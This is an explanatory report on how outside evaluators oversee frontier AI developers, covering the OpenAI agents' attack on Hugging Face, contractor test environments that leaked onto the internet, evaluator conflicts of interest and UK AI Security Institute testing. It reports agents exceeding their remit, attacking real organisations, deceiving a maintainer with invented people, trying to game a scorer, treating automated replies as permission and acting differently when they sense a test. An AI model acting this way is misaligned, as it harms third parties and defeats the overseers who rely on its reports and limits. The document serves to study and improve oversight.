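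The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would show them how the test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it. They had already found a way to generate the codes they needed, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code that came from the wrong method. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

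The evidence for the motive is weaker than the evidence for the numbers. It comes partly from an AI model's labels for 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and about 60 as mainly motivated by it, but the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. They also found that agents often acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task, but rarely stopped because of it. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

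### Redactions, edits and self-restraint

The agreement let the investigators give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, and let OpenAI remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, along with some counts and methods. The published report marks these gaps and states that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

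OpenAI also gave feedback, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings. Readers get far more of the evidence than METR could publish about Anthropic's research that autumn. But changes of emphasis and tone are harder to judge because readers can't see where they were made.

Wijk and colleagues also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and they say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They probably had little choice, since OpenAI could have refused the inquiry. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have to worry about whether developers would invite outsiders again.

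### What they could not check

OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The investigators did not examine:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
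- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies;
- the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and any attacks on unrelated targets.

The outside investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer access either. Their report therefore explains the agents' actions much better than it explains why OpenAI failed to prevent them, and a company needs to understand why it failed in order to prevent a repeat.

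The investigators also shared a tool with OpenAI. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol in a deliberate lie, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the analysis was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Another company's model might have made different mistakes, but OpenAI would have had an obvious reason not to send its transcripts to a competitor.

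### The dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators, and Balesni says he also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Both men said OpenAI had linked their dismissal to their contact with outsiders. In posts carried by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put it in writing. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

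Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to revoke it.

OpenAI disputes their account. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement carried by the Financial Express (*OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*), the company said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It has published no details that would let an outsider decide who is right.

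The dismissals could silence other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni said on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones (CNBC, 2026). He is a party to the dispute, but staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe.

Evaluators need to talk with the developer's researchers because they can't ask for a record they don't know about. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had assembled the data. Several researchers also told them that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, before the period the investigators were examining.

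The law protects only some of this speech. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to public bodies and to managers. Neither law lists private evaluators such as METR among those an employee may tell. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify for protection, depending on what he reported, but his conversations with METR would be harder to protect under either law. In the September letter on embedded evaluators, AI researchers asked for protection from retaliation, which would help fill this gap if it became law.

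### Incidents that outsiders have not heard of

An outside investigator also depends on the developer to reveal that something happened. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over Hugging Face and other incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI admitted this later, in a series of disclosures that followed the Hugging Face revelations. METR and Redwood could not have uncovered this themselves, because attacks on unrelated targets were outside their scope.

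According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This total comes only from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of confirmed attacks. The outside team examined one of the incidents.

### Comparison with an accident investigator

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate without an invitation from the airline. Congress funds the Board, which can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena evidence. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts to help establish the facts, but the Board's own staff write the analysis. Wijk and colleagues had comparable expertise but none of these powers. OpenAI chose them, set the dates, selected the first records and could redact the report.

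The NTSB can't order an airline to change anything either. It makes recommendations, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, can ground aircraft. An AI accident board would need a similar partner to get an AI system stopped.

The power to compel evidence doesn't guarantee quick answers. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), and no court has ruled on the case. If the state is right, three invited researchers saw far more in August than a prosecutor with a subpoena did in the autumn. But unlike METR,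 which could only have complained, the state can ask a court to enforce its demand.

The lawsuit may also make developers less willing to invite investigators. Its figure of about 700 attacking agents matches the one in the outside report, so a company may conclude that openness helps its opponents in court. US law reduces this problem for transport accidents by barring the use of the NTSB's final reports in lawsuits for damages, but a voluntary AI investigation has no such protection.

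### OpenAI's outside assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included time for the company to fix problems before publication. Talks over publication rights followed, and on 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the tasks ITPro describes with the terms Mother Jones and ITPro report. METR will examine reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

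| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold material |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
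| Goodfire | Faults that appear in models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

METR's new task extends to training, which the Hugging Face inquiry had to leave out, but contact with staff remains restricted. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved, it must involve the company before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who remembers the October dismissals has good reason not to approach an assessor under those rules. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's team.

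OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The assessors can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. Korbak called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. On 28 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. He concluded that the programme still gave assessors less access than employees have, and hoped that OpenAI would use it as a step towards the access Altman had promised.

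## Test contractors, staff and methods shared between developers

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and other outside testers serve several developers too. Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, tests new models' hacking ability before developers release them. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded it in 2023. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that it has roughly 45 employees and about $80 million from investors including Sequoia Capital. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

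### One contractor's error at four developers

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular invented the company's name, which turned out to match a real web domain. The instructions gave the correct addresses inside the mock network, and nearly every run stayed there. But the test machines had a live internet connection, and in a handful of runs a model attacked the real company.

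Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and OpenAI's models had similar instructions. Anthropic had left off the classifiers that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Isolation was therefore the main protection for people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company knew the isolation was missing.

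The worst of Anthropic's cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, which reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The model recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased Anthropic model broke into a third organisation, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Google says Gemini also stopped by itself in all three of its cases, according to *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* in The Brussels Times. Maundrill's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (2026) reports that Meta's model exploited a security flaw at a third party.

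| Models | Break-in | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three other models | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Possibly May | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Possibly May | Irregular told Meta in late July | By 6 August |
| Google | May | Google or Irregular, in July | 18 September |

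The January break-in therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, the earliest of Anthropic's other cases for about three months, and Google's for about two. The dates for OpenAI and Meta are uncertain. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all the incidents in May, which doesn't fit the dates Anthropic gives for its own incidents.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. Irregular points out that such events usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag almost everything a model does in a hacking test. That explains why nobody spotted the attacks in the logs, but not why nobody checked the connection, since a tester can find out whether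 a machine reaches the internet without reading any logs.

The two companies do not seem to have settled who was responsible for that check. Irregular built the environment and left the internet connection open. Anthropic told its models that there was no connection but had not confirmed this, and it blamed a misunderstanding between the companies. Anthropic accepted that either company could have tested the internet routes beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. Irregular has since promised to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the earlier records were inadequate.

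Irregular also disabled the scenario, expanded its human review and set up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It plans to recheck invented company names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after the first check. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and promised closer checks of its contractors. OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Google worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, according to Heather Adkins, a Google security executive quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

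Irregular says every disclosure concerns one issue that came from one scenario. Anthropic describes three scenarios, and the unlucky company name explains only one of them. All three had the open connection, so the fault probably extended beyond the scenario Irregular described.

### Errors that spread between companies

A contractor like Irregular can be a useful extra check for any one developer, because its engineers may not share the developer's mistaken beliefs. But if Irregular's test is faulty, every client gets the same faulty test.

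Suppose four developers each need one hacking test, and any tester has a 10% chance of making a serious error. If they use four separate testers who err independently, the chance that all four developers receive a faulty test is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If they share one tester, it is one in ten. But sharing lowers the chance that at least one developer receives a faulty test from about 34% to 10%. Each developer faces a 10% risk in both cases, so none has much reason of its own to pay for a different tester.

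How much the concentration matters depends on the kind of error. When a test environment leaks, four break-ins through one contractor do roughly the same damage as four through different contractors. A wrong judgement about a model's abilities is worse when every developer shares it, because none has a correct result to compare with its own. Irregular makes judgements about models' abilities. It concluded, for example, that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not pose a significant risk as hacking tools, partly because they sometimes ignored important information they had just found. If Irregular's method underestimated that kind of ability, several developers could release poorly protected models at about the same time, and a regulator who compared their reports would find that they agreed.

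A shared contractor may also face the time pressure that outside testing was meant to avoid. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations for a client, so a developer in a hurry to launch can also rush the contractor's tests.

Sharing a contractor had one clear benefit in July. Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular could then fix the fault for all its clients at once, whereas separate contractors would each have had to discover it or read about it.

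The public had to wait much longer. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), although it had already told Google. Google's confirmation came only after press reports, 50 days after Anthropic's announcement. Google had considered disclosure unnecessary because Gemini's safety mechanisms ultimately stopped the model, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*.

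Irregular said it waited to publish its account until its customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. Security experts complained that the account gave no total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. A contractor that waits for its clients to speak first can't do much to warn the public about an error that affects all of them.

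Constantin argues that the incidents are mainly about managing a supplier, and much less about four companies losing control of their models. That explains the open connection, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration, then later backed away from that view. When a shared contractor makes a mistake, all its clients have the same convenient explanation for what their models did.

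The incidents show that one contractor's error can affect at least four developers, and that the developers' own monitoring can miss it for months. They don't show that using fewer contractors causes more break-ins. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties in its evaluations, but this was an initial scan, and Anthropic's first scan had missed a case. No one has shown that Irregular misjudged how dangerous a model was, so the evidence that a shared contractor could misjudge risk for several developers is much weaker than the evidence that it could fail to contain their models.

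### Colleagues, friends and shareholders

Developers and their evaluators also hire from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Others move from evaluators to developers. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had come from Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI. A shared background can lead a company and its evaluator to neglect the same danger, but it also helps the evaluator, because a former insider knows which records to request and which reassurances to doubt.

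Hopes of a future job are a separate problem, because an evaluator who wants to join Anthropic next year has a reason to avoid annoying it. This probably affects a report's tone more than its facts, since the company and other evaluators can check the facts. Readers would rarely be able to tell that an evaluator had softened a finding, because it would look just like an honest judgement that the problem is minor.

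METR discloses that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Informal conversation there could help METR hear about problems early, but it could also lead METR and Anthropic to form the same optimistic view together and later count it as two independent opinions.

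Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw if it faced the same rules. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

Defenders of shared testers usually reply that almost nobody else can do the work. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's hacking abilities, told The Indian Express that the industry needs testers such as Irregular, though with better safeguards. The shortage of testers is a good reason to use METR, but it doesn't make METR more independent. The argument is also stronger for some tasks than for others. Judging whether a new training method is dangerous may take someone who has worked at a developer, but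 an ordinary network engineer can find an open internet connection, and many statisticians could have found the flaws METR identified in Anthropic's staff survey.

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it is lenient. But it has so far accepted Anthropic's main conclusions that the risk from its models was low. This acceptance doesn't settle whether METR is lenient, because an honest evaluator would accept the conclusions if they were right, and a friendly one would accept them even if they were wrong.

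Money can also link a developer and its evaluator indirectly. The writer Kevin Bass claims that Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund organisations that support METR. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but had not verified it. Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass names, says the shares did not go to his organisation.

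Even if Bass is right about the money, he would need to show that it influenced METR's findings. The worry would be that METR's staff know a donor loses money when they criticise Anthropic harshly. Irregular has a comparable commercial tie, because Sequoia has invested in both Irregular and OpenAI. Shared owners could make both a tester and a developer reluctant to report something that would delay a profitable release.

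### The same tests and the same models

Evaluators with no personal ties to a developer can still repeat its mistakes if they use its methods. For example, METR calculates its best-known measure, the time horizon, by timing people on software tasks, giving the same tasks to a model, and fitting a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative sample of its own peers. If those people were slower than typical experts, everyone who relies on the measure would overestimate the models by the same factor.

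Witkin also cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. One difference is that none of the tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, and a developer and an evaluator who both relied on this benchmark would have learned nothing from it about that danger. Evaluators can also borrow a developer's measure. METR used Anthropic's capability index to estimate the company's acceleration, so a flaw in the index would have distorted METR's estimate too.

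Once a public test and its solutions are online, they may also end up in a model's training data. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a published set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and has since added newer sets. If a model has trained on the challenges, its score partly reflects memorization. An outside evaluator who repeats the test gets the same inflated score and may take it as confirmation.

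The developer's own models often read the test transcripts as well. Anthropic's first review of its test runs used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set that included the January break-in. Anthropic found that set only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, so METR's review helped uncover an incident before METR received the files.

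Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is much better evidence than the first search, but it still depends on Claude recognising a real attack, which some Claude models had failed to do during the tests. If METR worked only from the cases Claude had picked out, it would miss any that Claude had missed.

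A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over the safety of Opus 4.6 was that this could have made Anthropic's results too reassuring (METR, 2026). METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, and suspected there was more. An outside evaluator would get the same false reassurance if its tests looked to the model like Anthropic's.

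In Irregular's tests, models made the reverse error and took the real world for a test. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Developers want to know what a model does when it believes its actions have real consequences, and they can't observe that when a model makes either error.

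### Remedies and their costs

Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that arise when people move between developers and evaluators. US law stops an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit at the firm within the previous year. AI evaluators could similarly bar someone who leaves OpenAI from assessing OpenAI for a year. This would be a small restriction, because the person could still assess Anthropic or Google. They could also bar evaluators from taking a job at a company for a year after assessing it. That would be a greater burden, since evaluators would have to turn down well-paid offers, and organisations such as METR might have to raise salaries or lose recruits.

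Longer bans would protect independence more, but a former insider's knowledge would quickly become outdated. If METR is right that Anthropic recently made about two years of progress in one year, someone who waited two years could return to a company that had made four years of normal progress. A year looks like a reasonable compromise. Neither rule addresses friendships or shared offices. An evaluator can keep staff off cases that involve their friends or partners, although a team of six can't do this often.

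A ban on equity is simple to apply to evaluators, who can sell their shares or recuse themselves. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell, so a strict ban would exclude some of the people with the most relevant experience until the company goes public. Applying the ban to donors is much harder. Some of the largest funders of AI safety work may own stakes in AI companies, and an evaluator that refused their money would have to shrink or replace it with government funding. The September letter on embedded evaluators prohibits rewards that depend on findings, but its minimum terms don't address donors' shares. Public disclosure of large donors' holdings would be an easier first step, and it would have let readers check Bass's claim.

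Using several evaluators helps most when their methods differ. A second company adds little if it runs the same benchmark as the first and uses the same model to read the results. A better arrangement would be for one company to write new tasks and use another developer's model to read transcripts, while the other interviewed staff and examined training records. The developer would have to pay for more staff time and computing power, and trust more organisations with unreleased models.

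Each extra evaluator also gives thieves another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Each extra evaluator also adds another test environment that might leak, which is why separate testers in the earlier example had a 34% chance of at least one serious error. Using several evaluators therefore makes more sense for judging how dangerous a model is than for running hazardous hacking tests, where a few well-inspected facilities may be safer.

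Developers have a harder time tuning a model to test questions they haven't seen. Such tests are expensive because each new model may need a new set. Running the tasks through a developer's system reveals them to the developer, unless the developer agrees not to keep them. Irregular's short deadlines would leave little time to write new ones.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer and the evaluator to catch each other's mistakes. If the developer can't inspect a test, it can't notice that a company invented for the test has a real website. The evaluator can reduce this problem by letting others inspect the network settings while keeping the tasks secret. Before each run, the developer or a separate security firm would try to reach the internet from the test machines, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. Tests that need internet access would require a different check,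 but the exercises in which models from four developers attacked real organisations were supposed to run without it.

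## The UK AI Security Institute: public testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests leading models before and after their release. Taxpayers fund it, so a developer that dislikes its findings can't cut its budget or replace it with a more lenient tester. But if only the developer can run a model, AISI needs the developer's permission to test it, as METR does.

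The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of building evidence about advanced AI so that policymakers understood what they were regulating. In mid-2026 AISI had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Some of its leaders used to work for companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, then interim director, came from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. By the end of November that year, the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

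A government tester can employ people with security clearance and ask the intelligence agencies how real attackers work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, helped review the simulated company network that AISI used for its hardest hacking test. A private evaluator would struggle to get the same help, especially when it involves classified knowledge about biological weapons.

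### How a test proceeds

AISI tests a model by agreement with its developer. Because the agreement is voluntary, the developer decides whether to share the model before release, which version to share and how early. The detailed terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they guarantee AISI any minimum time.

Time matters because the tests are getting longer. On AISI's hardest network, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. AISI can run many copies at once, but with only the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular usually gets, it would have little chance to find a fault in the set-up, correct it and start again.

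AISI disables a developer's classifiers, with the developer's cooperation, when it tests what a model can do, and leaves the safeguards on and tries to get round them when it tests how well they work. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

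AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can fix flaws before launch. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers have good reason to welcome these tests, since they would rather hear about a flaw from AISI than from an attacker.

AISI also publishes some results. In 2026, its posts on the strongest models tended to follow the developers' own announcements, and by then the public may have a different version from the one AISI tested. When AISI published alarming results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

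### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed that it was too powerful for general release. An outside check was useful because a company can attract customers and attention by exaggerating how powerful its model is. AISI had early access to the model and had been running hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems on the same terms, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out.

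AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office systems.

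A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is firmer evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

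Neither network had defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. Anthropic had already restricted access to the model and is not known to have changed anything because of AISI's results.

### The July runs on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI's own testing put people outside the tests at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on two simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. From 25 to 28 July, models in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, some aimed at real people.

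| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures suggest that Mythos 5 was more likely to misbehave than Sol, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to others.

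In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a government experiment, rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

In some runs, faulty instructions from AISI made the task harder and led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its remit. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their remit in runs where they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. But they did not specifically forbid the agents to use the internet or deceive people, because it had not been clear to AISI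 that models with safety training needed such instructions.

There had been warnings before the misconduct on the live internet began on 25 July. In April AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it runs tests, had worked out AISI's name and inferred who one of its human operators was. On 21 July AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

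AISI had no product to launch or investors to please, but it made the same kind of mistake as private testers. Disabling classifiers and allowing internet access had been common practice in the field.

AISI discovered its problem much sooner than Irregular's clients discovered theirs. Its general security monitoring detected strange traffic on 28 July, about three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents that could have stopped them earlier.

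Most of the known changes were at AISI. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. OpenAI's promise to review its terms with outside testers covered these runs as well as Irregular's, but there is no known change to either model as a result.

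### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI later found a safer way to study the same behaviour, by simulating the outside world as well as the target network. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra this way before its release, with its cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which harms a target through software it relies on, even though that software was outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked others.

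Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked, so a developer that counted requests for permission might have rated Astra the most careful.

Other test results did favour Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a different simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious misconduct flags over 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. The two sets of results are compatible because a model can behave better on most tasks but worse in situations where earlier models failed. AISI had used what it learned from past incidents to look for such situations. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation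 and acted differently because of them.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking because the model had reached OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI is not known to have changed anything because of AISI's test. Socket reports that OpenAI included AISI's findings in the system card, the model's technical safety document, but left them out of the launch announcement. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

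### The December test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would breach it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so its 12 runs would cost roughly $2,000. At that price, getting access to a model is harder for AISI than paying to test it.

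AISI had made another set-up error, which gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. This time AISI had turned off internet access, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error made the result harder to interpret but did not put outsiders at risk.

The results also reached people who could act on them without OpenAI's help. The NCSC told British organisations to reassess their defences and to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. It cautioned that the test had no human defenders and didn't prove that AI could break into any well-protected network.

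### What AISI cannot require

AISI can't block a release or force a developer to allow a test. It is less clear whether AISI can publish findings over a developer's objection, because the testing agreements are not public and no such dispute is publicly known. Even if AISI has that right, it could lose access to the next model by using it.

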